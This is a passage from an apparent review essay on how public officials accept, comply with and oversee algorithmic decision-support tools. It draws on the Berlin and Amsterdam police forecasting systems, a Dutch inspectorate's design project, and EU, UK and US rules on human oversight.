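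The most detailed evidence comes from another Delft dissertation, *Public Organizations in Transition* (Van Krimpen, 2026), which studied a Dutch inspectorate that enforces environmental and transport rules. A core team of six developed a tool that gives online advertisements for certain greenhouse gases a risk score, so that inspectors can decide which companies to look into. Inspectors labelled old advertisements as suspicious or not, and developers trained the model on these labels. Van Krimpen followed the work for a year, attended meetings and carried out 14 interviews.

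The project created a sense of ownership. Inspectors and developers met regularly from the start and agreed on a goal, and one inspector said, "we really developed it together". Another inspector who had taken part explained the tool to colleagues who had not.

But the project also attracted people who were already keen. It belonged to a programme known within the inspectorate as the place for innovation, and inspectors who liked technology asked to join. This self-selection can make involvement seem to increase acceptance even when it changes nobody's mind. Suppose 30 of an inspectorate's 100 inspectors would accept almost any reasonable tool, and 10 of those 30 join the design team. Afterwards all 10 participants accept the tool, compared with 20 of the other 90, or 22 percent.

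The participants learned less about each other's work than one might expect. Developers and inspectors still used different words for the same things, and one data scientist said that data science was "like magic" to many inspectors. An inspector complained that the developers had no idea what an inspection looked like. Van Krimpen argues that a temporary project cannot pass on knowledge built up over years of practice. Some of what participants did learn was discouraging. One inspector had expected the tool to uncover companies unknown to the inspectorate, but it did not.

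Meanwhile, a new gap opened between inspectors who had taken part and those who had not. Those who had not taken part had no share in the project's language or results. Some of them had expected the tool to solve their problems outright, while a participant thought it just made the job easier. As the team became closer, it might have become harder to hand the tool over to everyone else.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), based on a two-year study of a US child welfare agency, provides some evidence that tools work better when they fit the way their users work. It describes a simple tool built around how caseworkers make decisions, which led to better outcomes for families. The agency also had to invest heavily in the conditions for using the tool properly, so the improvement may have come partly from the tool's fit or mostly from that investment. A tool can also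 suit caseworkers even if none of them helped design it.

None of these studies tests one route separately from the others. Grimon and Mills mention that workers helped design the risk score used in their Colorado trial, but the trial did not test what difference this made.

To isolate the effect of taking part in design, an agency could invite staff to join a design team, choose half of the volunteers at random, and later give everyone the same finished tool. Both halves would have been equally keen at the start and would be using the same software, so neither selection nor fit could explain a difference between them. Any difference would have to come from taking part, through knowledge, ownership or something similar. A short test of how the tool works could show whether participants had learned more. To measure the effect of fit, the agency could give some offices a version designed with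 officials and others a version designed without them, then compare only staff who had joined neither team.

Such a study should record what officials do with the tool as well as what they think of it.

### When the right answer is to drop the tool

If a sense of ownership can make people like a tool they helped to build, it can do so even when the tool is poor. Participants also have reasons to want a result. The inspectors in van Krimpen's study had taken time from their ordinary work, and their managers did not assess them on innovation. One worried about investing scarce time and ending up with nothing. After a year, someone in that position may find it hard to conclude that having no tool is the best outcome.

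Organisers can also treat a refusal as a misunderstanding. One interviewee in a study by Dankloff and colleagues recalled that citizens had said no to a municipality's model. The interviewee thought they "did not get it" and had rejected technology in general. This may have been true, but if an agency counts agreement as informed and refusal as ignorant, consultation can only support the project. Agencies could easily dismiss caseworkers' objections to a tool in the same way.

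A city can consult people about an algorithm and still proceed despite their objections, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the project in 2025. The city had built a model to select welfare applications for closer investigation, and hoped it would be fairer than earlier systems of this kind. It consulted a council that represents benefit recipients. The council opposed the model, but the city went ahead with a pilot in 2023.

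Tests before the pilot showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, and the developers adjusted the training data to correct this. With real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

The city continued the project despite the council's objection and stopped it only after the pilot produced poor results. If the results had been good, the city could have cited the consultation as a sign of legitimacy, even though the people it consulted had objected. The council represented the people the model would score, not the caseworkers who would use it, so the case is weak evidence on whether involving officials makes them more accepting of such tools. It is better evidence that a pilot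 can lead an agency to stop a project if the agency compares the tool with its existing staff and is willing to act on the results.

Agencies can lower the risk of legitimising a bad tool by recruiting some sceptics, who are more likely to ask whether the work needs a tool at all, and by letting the design team recommend against having one. They can also decide before a pilot which results would end the project. Lower Saxony's police, for example, could have set a minimum share of shifts in which officers opened the map. They could then have found the problem by checking the log-ins, without six months of observation.

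## How rank and management shape use and acceptance

Lower Saxony's police could have raised log-ins to their burglary map by ordering officers to open it at the start of every shift. The extra log-ins would have shown *compliance* with the order rather than acceptance of the map. Managers mostly see compliance, because that is what the software records.

### What a superior can do

Superiors can affect how officials use a tool in at least six ways. The effects in the table are what one would expect from the incentives, since no study has measured all six:

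| What the superior does | Likely effect on compliance | Likely effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Orders officials to use the tool | They open it and record that they did | Little, unless they discover that it helps |
| Monitors overrides | Fewer overrides, including correct ones | Lower, if officials feel distrusted |
| Rewards use | More use wherever the reward depends on it | Unclear, since officials may want only the reward |
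| Blames officials when an override goes wrong | Fewer overrides | None, or lower |
| Protects officials who followed the tool | More agreement with it | Higher, but because it is safe rather than because it is good |
| Endorses the tool | Higher, especially if staff hear an order | Higher, if staff trust the superior's judgement |

Endorsement is the only one of the six that works mainly by changing what officials believe about the tool. A sergeant who says the forecast picked up a series of burglaries the station had missed gives colleagues a reason to try it. But if the sergeant also writes their appraisals, those colleagues may agree in public and keep their doubts to themselves.

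Earlier research cited in *More than a digital system* (Giest and Klievink, 2022) found that caseworkers were more willing to diverge from national goals when their immediate political superiors supported this. So a local chief who tells staff to trust their own judgement could probably weaken an order from headquarters.

### Blame for overriding and cover for following

Blame and cover both discourage overrides, and a small calculation shows how strongly. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that the tool is wrong about a case. A mistaken override would bring blame *B*, and following a mistaken output would bring blame *F*. An official who wants only to avoid blame will override when the expected blame for overriding is lower:

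(1 − p) × B < p × F, which means p > B / (B + F)

If wrongly overriding the tool and wrongly following it bring equal blame, the official overrides whenever the tool is more likely to be wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings four times as much blame, the official overrides only when more than 80 percent sure that the tool is wrong. If following the tool gives complete cover, the blame for wrongly following it (*F*) is zero, and the official never overrides, however obvious the error.

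Monitoring can create this imbalance even if managers punish both mistakes equally. Suppose they review every override but only one in ten of the decisions that follow the tool. The expected blame for a mistaken override is then ten times as high, and an official who wants only to avoid blame needs to be about 91 percent sure that the tool is wrong before overriding it. Officials who also care about the citizen will override when less certain, because harming someone by following bad advice matters to them even when nobody blames them.

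An agency cannot tell from its override rate whether officials follow a tool because they fear blame for overriding it or because it gives them cover. Officials who have cover may welcome the tool because it makes hard decisions less of a burden. Those who fear blame, as the Polish counsellors feared their supervisors' reaction, may resent it.

Löbel and Schuppan (2021), in *Potenziale und Herausforderungen einer neuen Datenorientierung im Kontext öffentlicher Aufgabenwahrnehmung*, argue that anyone who departs from a machine's proposal is under pressure, especially if the decision turns out to be wrong, because the proposal looks more objective. They suggest a rule, like right of way in traffic, that the human decision takes precedence and that an official who turns out to be wrong owes no more justification than usual. In the calculation above, this would bring *B* down towards *F*. The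 proposal is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether officials would believe such a promise.

There is little direct evidence on blame. The Swiss experiment with employment caseworkers probably comes closest, since the caseworkers shifted their meetings in the direction that fear of blame would predict. Drawing on earlier work, Giest and Klievink also suggest that officials may decide according to what they expect their superiors or the system to confirm. If so, some disagreements never become overrides, because the official gives way before recording a view.

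### Berlin and Amsterdam

Police in Berlin and Amsterdam used similar forecasting software but managed it differently. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels compared the two forces in a 2021 article, *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations*. According to *L’algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, Université Laval's summary of the article, the researchers chose the cities because they had comparable technology but different organisations. They interviewed staff at several levels, read policy documents, and sorted the interview material under three headings from the organisational theorist Wanda Orlikowski: what people could do with the system, how they thought they should use it, and what they knew or assumed about it.

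Berlin's system, KrimPro, predicts home burglaries. It divides the city into squares of 400 by 400 metres, gives each a daily risk score, and marks the high-risk ones for three days. Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) covered several types of crime and coloured its map yellow, orange or red as the risk rose. Its squares measured 125 by 125 metres, according to its entry in the national Algorithm Register. For each square, CAS counted recent incidents of a given crime and known suspects living nearby, then used logistic regression to turn these counts into a probability.

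The main differences lay in what happened to the map afterwards:

| | Berlin | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Who worked with the system | A central staff office | Intelligence specialists |
| What local police received | A colour-coded map as a PDF | Weekly advice and daily briefings that drew on the map |
| Choice of crimes | Home burglary only | Users could select the crimes to display |
| Room to depart from the output | Much narrower | Wider |
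| Management's approach | Monitored compliance | Pressed for use without monitoring it |

Local staff in Berlin had no training in KrimPro, saw it as a black box and reported strong pressure to follow its advice. In Amsterdam, the organisation stressed that specialists should add their own knowledge to the output. The great majority of interviewees there found CAS helpful, though a minority of the specialists thought it added nothing. Staff in both cities disputed how their force used its system.

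Meijer and colleagues call Berlin's pattern an "algorithmic cage", in which the software strengthens managers' existing control, and Amsterdam's an "algorithmic colleague", in which it strengthens professional judgement. They link the patterns to different ideas of what makes a police force legitimate. In Berlin, legitimacy was thought to come from a rational organisation supported by algorithms, while in Amsterdam it was thought to come from the quality of the professionals' work, so a tool was worth having if it improved that work. Since the software was so similar in both cities, they conclude that an algorithm does not lead to one form of organisation.

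"Colleague" fits the intelligence specialists better than it fits the officers on patrol. According to Université Laval's summary, CAS was invisible to most of the organisation. An Amsterdam officer told at a briefing to watch a street might not have known that software had suggested it. That officer could question the briefing but not the forecast. Going to the street also doesn't show whether the officer accepted CAS. Some of the contrast between the cities may therefore come from comparing specialists who worked with one system and local police who received the results of the other.

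### How rank promoted KrimPro

Lorenz (2019) found in *The algocracy*, a master's thesis on the Berlin police, that "rewards and hierarchical mechanisms" promoted the use of KrimPro's advice. Lorenz proposes the term *algocracy* for an organisation that coordinates its work through automated advice. Hospitals and detective squads traditionally rely on training, so managers can leave skilled people to handle unusual cases. In an algocracy, the advice standardises that work instead, which gives managers more control over it. Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021) developed the idea in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations* and concluded that KrimPro centralised control over complex police processes.

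Löbel and Schuppan give the fullest account of how this worked. In 2019 they interviewed 12 people in the Berlin police, including developers, analysts and local managers, and read internal reports and evaluations. Between 6:00 and 6:30 each morning, the central office retrieved the forecast, checked it, and emailed the map to the six local directorates with a list of the burglaries it was based on. Analysts there assessed the map and added what they knew. For instance, if police had arrested a serial burglar the day before, KrimPro would not have that information and would keep predicting burglaries in that area.

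Local police could use a KrimPro forecast to justify requesting extra officers from the force's central reserve of 16 companies. Local managers liked having the help, but they were less happy that their own analyses now counted for less unless the algorithm agreed. "Why aren't we allowed to say where they should all go?" one person asked.

A manager who wants extra officers has a reason to cite KrimPro's forecast whether or not it is accurate. The Danish caseworkers who wanted software to back their requests for medical records had a similar motive. Löbel and Schuppan point out that forecasts led to reinforcements because of how the force had organised the work, and that people had not expected the link to become so automatic.

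Rank influenced use less openly. Staff in Berlin had no formal duty to follow the forecasts, and the interviewees rejected the idea of one. But the central office had urged directorates that did not use KrimPro to follow its forecasts, and some staff felt that this devalued their knowledge. One complained, "Now the computer thinks it's smarter than us."

Acceptance varied with people's jobs. Some interviewees thought that managers with no part in the analysis were easier to persuade than analysts. The central office considered the heads of local detective squads, whose work had been to know the area and spot its patterns, especially sceptical. One interviewee said that the more successful a unit was, the more it rejected KrimPro. This was an impression, but it makes sense, since a unit that already knows where burglars are active has the least to gain. Uniformed officers gave mostly positive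 feedback after a six-month trial, but their own force ran the evaluation while the central office was promoting the system, so some may have been polite.

Analysts had formal control over the forecasts but little effective control. They did not know enough about the data to understand how KrimPro produced its forecasts, the central office had no capacity to train them, and nobody told them whether a forecast had come true. They stepped in only when they saw an obvious error and otherwise accepted the software's output.

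Patrol officers had more freedom and often decided for themselves whether to drive through a marked area. In one squad, staff noted the forecast and ticked it off on the patrol form, which looks a lot like symbolic compliance. The developers had also wanted local units to assess the maps independently so that KrimPro would not seem like an order from above, and they planned to hand the whole system over to the directorates, partly to raise acceptance. Pressure and local freedom existed side by side, so a single label for the whole force would be misleading.

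The Berlin studies are also not fully independent of each other, because Lorenz worked on three of them and Schuppan on two. They may draw on some of the same interviews and probably share an outlook.

### What became of the two systems

The Dutch police began phasing out CAS on 1 December 2025, after about ten years. A member of parliament later asked about its legal basis, the risk of discrimination and why the police had kept it for so long. The justice minister's March 2026 reply, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* (Van Weel, 2026), states that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. A review found that the criteria for CAS no longer met current standards, and the police decided that fixing the shortcomings would take more effort than it was worth.

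Working well alongside specialists did not keep CAS in use, and it may have made the system harder to evaluate. If specialists combine a forecast with informants' tips and their own experience, it is hard to tell what the forecast contributed. To measure this, a police force would have to record the specialists' advice before and after they saw the map.

Berlin was still using KrimPro at the end of 2022. After nine months of an extended trial, the force had tried to measure its effect by comparing marked areas with high, medium, and low or no police presence. Burglary rates differed by 10 to 12 percent between levels and were lower where presence was higher. But commanders had not assigned patrols at random, and the comparison tested patrolling more than forecasting. Even if patrols deter burglars, KrimPro might be sending officers to places that local analysts would have chosen anyway, as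 several of the analysts believed.

### How a forecast reaches the patrol car

Several people may handle a forecast before a patrol officer hears of it. *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021), based on a three-year study of predictive policing in Germany and Switzerland, describes the process as a chain of "translation" in which police record crimes as data, software analyses the data, staff turn the results into maps and messages, and patrols act on them. The patrols may change where crimes occur, which changes the data for the next forecast.

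In one scene, set in a Swiss police station on a Monday morning in 2016, an officer in a back office loads the weekend's burglaries into PRECOBS, a program that marks areas at increased risk for the next 72 hours. The officer checks the data behind each alert and dismisses one because the burglary seems to have come out of relationship troubles, so it is probably not the work of a professional who will strike again nearby. For every other alert, the officer writes a short memo with a map and recommended measures. The memos go to central planning and operations, then to local stations, whose patrols pay extra attention to the marked areas and may stop cars or check people.

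The officer in the back office effectively controls the software, because dismissing alerts is part of the job and the officer has the data to justify it. A patrol officer receives only the alerts that the back office did not dismiss, along with measures that have passed through central command. A patrol officer who stays away from a marked area may disagree with the forecast, but a supervisor may see this as ignoring an instruction. Research that counts patrols in marked areas as reliance on the algorithm will therefore partly measure obedience to the people who passed the forecast on.

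Patrol officers also get little feedback that might lead them to accept a forecast on its merits. Egbert and Leese explain that this kind of policing relies mostly on deterrence, so patrols may never see a burglar. A quiet night could mean that the forecast was correct and the patrol worked, or that the forecast was useless. Berlin's police told Löbel and Schuppan that prevention was less satisfying than catching someone, because its results appear only in statistics. An officer's opinion of a forecast therefore probably depends a good deal on who passes it on.

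### Why leaders adopt tools

The people who choose a tool face different pressures from the people who use it. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023) held 90-minute sessions with 16 people in three US public agencies: six leaders, six researchers or developers, two frontline managers and two frontline workers. Participants described how their agencies decided whether to build or adopt AI tools, then suggested what should guide future decisions.

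Agencies have turned to these tools to make up for scarce resources and to correct weaknesses in human decisions, such as bias. The second motive may explain some of the friction, because a leader who buys a tool to correct caseworkers' bias is also asking them to accept a criticism of their work.

In the study, leaders and developers who favoured AI believed that frontline workers' concerns were widespread and persistent, and they set out to "convince" these workers of the tools' value. But the workers gave different reasons for their concerns from those that leaders and developers attributed to them. A leader who assumes that staff fear new technology will reassure them about technology, which does not help a caseworker who thinks the tool answers the wrong question. The leader's endorsement can then fail even when staff respect the leader.

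Leaders did not all agree, so the divide was not simply between management and reluctant staff. Some people in relatively high positions wanted more community involvement and more careful thought about technical choices, and colleagues sometimes ignored or questioned them.

Leaders also faced outside pressure. Contracts with private suppliers gave the companies little reason to be open about how they had built and tested their tools, so an agency could end up promoting a product it had not been able to examine properly. Some interviewees worried that a tool meant for frontline staff could become evidence for or against the agency in court. If staff override a high score and a family later sues, the recorded score could be used against the agency. An agency that fears such blame may want its staff to agree with the tool, regardless of its own guidance on professional judgement.

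These findings come from only three of the 19 agencies the researchers identified as suitable. Contacts inside each agency also influenced who was interviewed. Agencies willing to discuss their doubts with academics may be more reflective than most. The study provides good evidence that leaders can misread their staff, but not a reliable estimate of how often they do.

### When management changes the job

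Managers can affect control and acceptance more by reorganising the work than by giving instructions about the tool. Giest and Klievink used legal and public documents to compare the system behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal with MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud.

In Michigan, the agency adopted the idea that software could handle fraud faster and more accurately than people, and it let go about a third of the staff who dealt directly with citizens. After criticism, it had to create new roles to oversee the system and its data. In the Netherlands, the organisation changed only gradually, but officials' work changed radically, and this led to wrong decisions about families' benefits.

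Michigan's system is a borderline case between decision support and automation, since it was partly meant to replace officials, but it is still relevant to acceptance. Some of Berlin's local police feared that a machine would replace them, and staff elsewhere who know of a case like Michigan's have some reason for that fear. A manager's praise for a tool will persuade few people who expect to lose their jobs to it. Job cuts also directly weaken effective control, because the people who leave take the experience needed to spot a strange result. Giest and Klievink worked from documents, so they can show how roles changed but not how officials felt about it.

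Organisations typically create new oversight posts after something goes wrong. Donatz-Fest, in *Organizing for Responsible Algorithmization*, calls this the "bureaucratic response", in which an organisation meets a new problem with rules, procedures and positions. The study examined how the Netherlands Police tried to use algorithms responsibly, and found that this response can both help and hinder. A new reviewer of algorithms, for example, would give officers someone to tell about a fault, but might also lead them to assume that checking was now the reviewer's job. Donatz-Fest recommends keeping the rules but adding quick practical fixes and more lasting structural changes.

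Van Weel attributes the decision to end CAS to a more rigorous system of reviewing algorithms, which the police had started to build about a year and a half before the minister's reply. By then officers had been using CAS for roughly nine years.

### How to isolate the effect of hierarchy

Berlin and Amsterdam differed in much more than hierarchy. Amsterdam's users could choose which crimes to display, its squares were smaller, and specialists interpreted the map before anyone acted on it. Berlin's local staff had no training. Any of these could explain why people in Amsterdam liked their system more. We cannot tell which differences mattered by comparing only two cities, and adding a third with its own laws and software would not help much.

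A better comparison would stay within one force. A book from the Politieacademie, the Dutch police academy, describes how four Dutch teams introduced predictive policing in pilots in Enschede, Groningen-Noord, Hoefkade and Hoorn. Such teams share a national employer, which removes some of the differences that exist between Berlin and Amsterdam. But four teams are too few for an experiment. If a force picked two at random to work under orders, there would be only six possible pairs, so even the clearest result in the expected direction would have a one-in-six chance of arising by luck.

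Suppose instead that a force had 40 stations with 50 officers each. Every station would get the same map and the same training, and a lottery would assign ten stations to each of four conditions:

- officers may use the map if they wish
- officers must use it
- officers must use it, and supervisors review every departure from it
- officers must use it, and supervisors review a random sample of all decisions

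The lottery has to assign whole stations, because officers at the same station talk to each other and share supervisors. This makes the experiment weaker than one that assigns 2,000 officers individually. With 50 officers per station, if 5 percent of the variation in officers' behaviour lies between stations, the sample gives as much information as about 580 independent officers (2,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05)).

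Vehicle locations would show whether officers complied with the order. To measure acceptance, the force could lift the order after six months and see who kept opening the map. If use in the ordered stations fell to the level of the voluntary ones, the order had produced only compliance. If use stayed higher, officers might have come to value the map or might have formed a habit, so the researchers would also need to ask them why in an anonymous survey.

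The force should check whether pressure makes officers follow bad forecasts too. Before the map goes out, local analysts could mark the forecasts they think are mistaken, without telling the patrols. If stations that review only departures from the forecast send more patrols to the marked areas than stations that review a sample of all decisions, then reviewing only departures is discouraging officers from overriding forecasts where the force most needs them to.

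Researchers need to test endorsement separately, because a chief who praises a tool is giving an opinion but also has the authority to give orders. In some stations the chief could present the map, and in others a respected officer of the same rank as the patrol officers could present it in the same words. If the colleague were just as persuasive, the chief's rank would explain little of the endorsement's effect.

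## What the law expects of the official who decides

Legislators, courts and regulators also tell officials how to treat a tool's advice, as superiors do, and their rules rest on assumptions about what an official knows and can do. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, and 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement but do not define the word.

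### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to or that a law authorises.

Most decision-support tools fall outside the article because an official makes the final decision. The article therefore rests on the assumption that the official's involvement protects the citizen. Green points out that this exclusion also gives an agency a reason to have someone approve every output without examining it. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture".

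The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the details secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Without this ruling, she could have had no explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not have known how the score worked.

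The ruling concerned a company's score and a private loan. It does not settle what happens when an agency calculates a score for its own staff to use, although the same reasoning could plausibly apply. If it did, a court would have to establish how heavily the officials relied on the score. The court could not determine this from how often they agreed with the score, and few agencies have a comparison with decisions made without it.

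Article 22 may change. A separate EU proposal would amend the GDPR, but disagreement delayed a vote on it in June 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 describes in more detail what the official should know and be able to do. It divides the duties between *providers*, who develop a system or have it developed, and *deployers*, who use it. A public authority can be either.

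| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers | Support staff in learning about AI | February 2025, with new wording since July 2026 |
| 14, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26, deployers | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give the job of oversight to suitable people | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

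The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes, explains that the amendment postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. Annex III includes tools that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits, so December 2027 is the relevant date for most high-risk tools that officials use. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they were already using into compliance.

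The Omnibus weakened Article 4. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. Agencies previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Both versions require only best efforts, but the old one specified a result that an inspector could have checked. An agency could now probably comply by running a course like Douglas County's, even if staff still wrongly believed afterwards that the score included criminal records.

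Article 14 is more demanding. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. But awareness may not prevent the bias. Green cites research in which it persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

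Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring effective control. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. The article does not set a minimum time per case or protect officials from blame for overriding the system. A court could interpret "support" to include both, but until one does, an agency that allows five minutes per interview could claim to comply.

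Elsewhere in the Act, an official's involvement can decide whether a use of AI is legal. Article 5 bans AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A police force that relies on this exception needs officers who start from those facts.

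### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

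The Act also allows more automation than before. An organisation can generally make significant decisions by software alone if it tells people about the decisions and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. So the test of meaningful involvement mainly determines whether a citizen gets these safeguards.

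The law gives the official's role considerable weight but does not specify how much time or knowledge the official needs. An immigration caseworker who reads the file and sometimes disagrees with the Home Office's tool is presumably meaningfully involved, while one who clicks "accept" on a long list is presumably not. Many caseworkers will fall somewhere in between. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases count, which could make the law clearer but could also allow a weak form of review to qualify as meaningful.

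### US federal rules and the meaning of "high-impact"

Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, set out the main US rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum does not bind counties such as Allegheny, and it gives members of the public no enforceable rights.

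The memorandum's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to services. Human oversight alone does not exempt a tool from these requirements. AI used as a principal basis for decisions on benefits or for forecasting crime is presumed to be high-impact.

For high-impact AI, agencies must give operators sufficient and periodic training, specific to the tool, in how to interpret and act on its output. They must also ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, take feedback from end-users and use it in decisions about the tool. The feedback requirement is one of the few provisions in these laws that touch on acceptance, although no one has to follow the feedback officials give. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in some circumstances,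 and small, short pilots are exempt.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tools. The federal technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had complied, a few appeared to have missed the deadline, and others had reclassified tools as not high-impact (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance records for 90 tools in use, while the Department of Homeland Security had published no update. Later, the Treasury's inspector general examined five high-impact uses at the IRS, the federal tax agency, and found that two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026).

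M-25-21 was still the governing standard in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) explained how to apply it to federal hiring. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally considers a tool not to be high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis. If the official approves the output without that review, the tool is high-impact.

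OPM's distinction is sensible because it depends on what the official does rather than on a formal right to decide. But it is somewhat circular, because training and monitoring help to make a review independent, and M-25-21 requires them only if the review is *not* independent. An agency that wrongly believes its staff check every record will exempt itself from the requirements most likely to reveal the mistake. It has to document its reasons, but OPM's test does not require it to find out whether staff notice errors.

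Homeland Security has since adopted the same boundary. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's earlier policy required human oversight when it used AI for significant or final decisions, but its new policy requires oversight only for high-impact uses. The department still prohibits relying solely on AI to make an arrest or deny a benefit.

Some of the tools that most restrict officials may fall outside these newer rules. M-25-21 excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and the AI Act covers systems that *infer* how to produce their outputs. Poland's profiling software added up points with fixed weights, so it might not have counted as AI under either. The GDPR, however, covers automated processing of personal data whatever the method.

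### Where the assumptions fail

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, examined these assumptions in September 2025. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is not a legal interpretation. It lists twelve common assumptions about technology, about people and about how the two interact, and illustrates them with cases, including these:

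| Assumption | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, had the final say on custody but often followed a tool's prediction of reoffending |
| Officials have the means to override | Some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides |
| Officials know what to do with the output | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training in interpreting a risk score for domestic violence |
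| Officials want to prevent harm | Staff on Australia's "Robodebt" welfare scheme had targets that rewarded issuing many debt notices over issuing correct ones |

The Australian case is useful here because none of the provisions above deals directly with an official's motives. An official who is trained, understands the tool and has full authority to reject its output can still approve a wrong debt notice because a manager counts how many the official approves.

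The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Officials need a means of intervening, the information to judge an output, the freedom to act on that judgement, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS places most of the responsibility for meeting these conditions on organisations and developers. It recommends enough time for each review, training that includes examples of the system failing, and audits of how often staff follow the tool. If staff rely heavily on a tool, the agency should treat the tool as if it were making the decisions.

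Another recommendation is to have two people check important decisions. If each notices 30 percent of the tool's errors, independently of the other, together they will notice 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. The gain will be smaller if both tend to miss the same errors, or if the second person assumes the output is fine because the first has approved it. The EDPS therefore suggests that the two could assess a case without seeing each other's decision.

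The paper is less helpful on explanations. It recommends that systems explain their decisions, but also lists as doubtful the assumption that explanations improve oversight. The recommendation and the doubt can both be right, but an agency would have to test whether its own explanations do improve oversight.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that these problems go deeper than poor implementation. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it expects the algorithm to predict better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes. Finding them can be harder than making the original prediction. Most of the research Green reviewed found that people are bad at it, often rejecting good advice and following bad advice. US judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were harsher on Black defendants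 when they did so.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis* shows how human oversight can make a doubtful tool seem acceptable. The court was concerned about errors and biases in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to consult it in sentencing because they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a tool can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, so judges have no reason to consult scores that are not allowed to change a sentence.

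Oversight rules can also shift blame onto frontline officials. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the technology blamed the people using it. The investigators had made mistakes, but the chief had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96 percent of the time. An agency that praises its software when it works can therefore still hold a frontline official responsible for the software's errors.

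Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which would make agency leaders justify a tool before anyone uses it. Some uses would be banned outright. For the others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people |
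| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it would first have to show that they do so successfully, in experiments with lay people and then with practitioners. It would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. The agency would keep monitoring the tool after launch.

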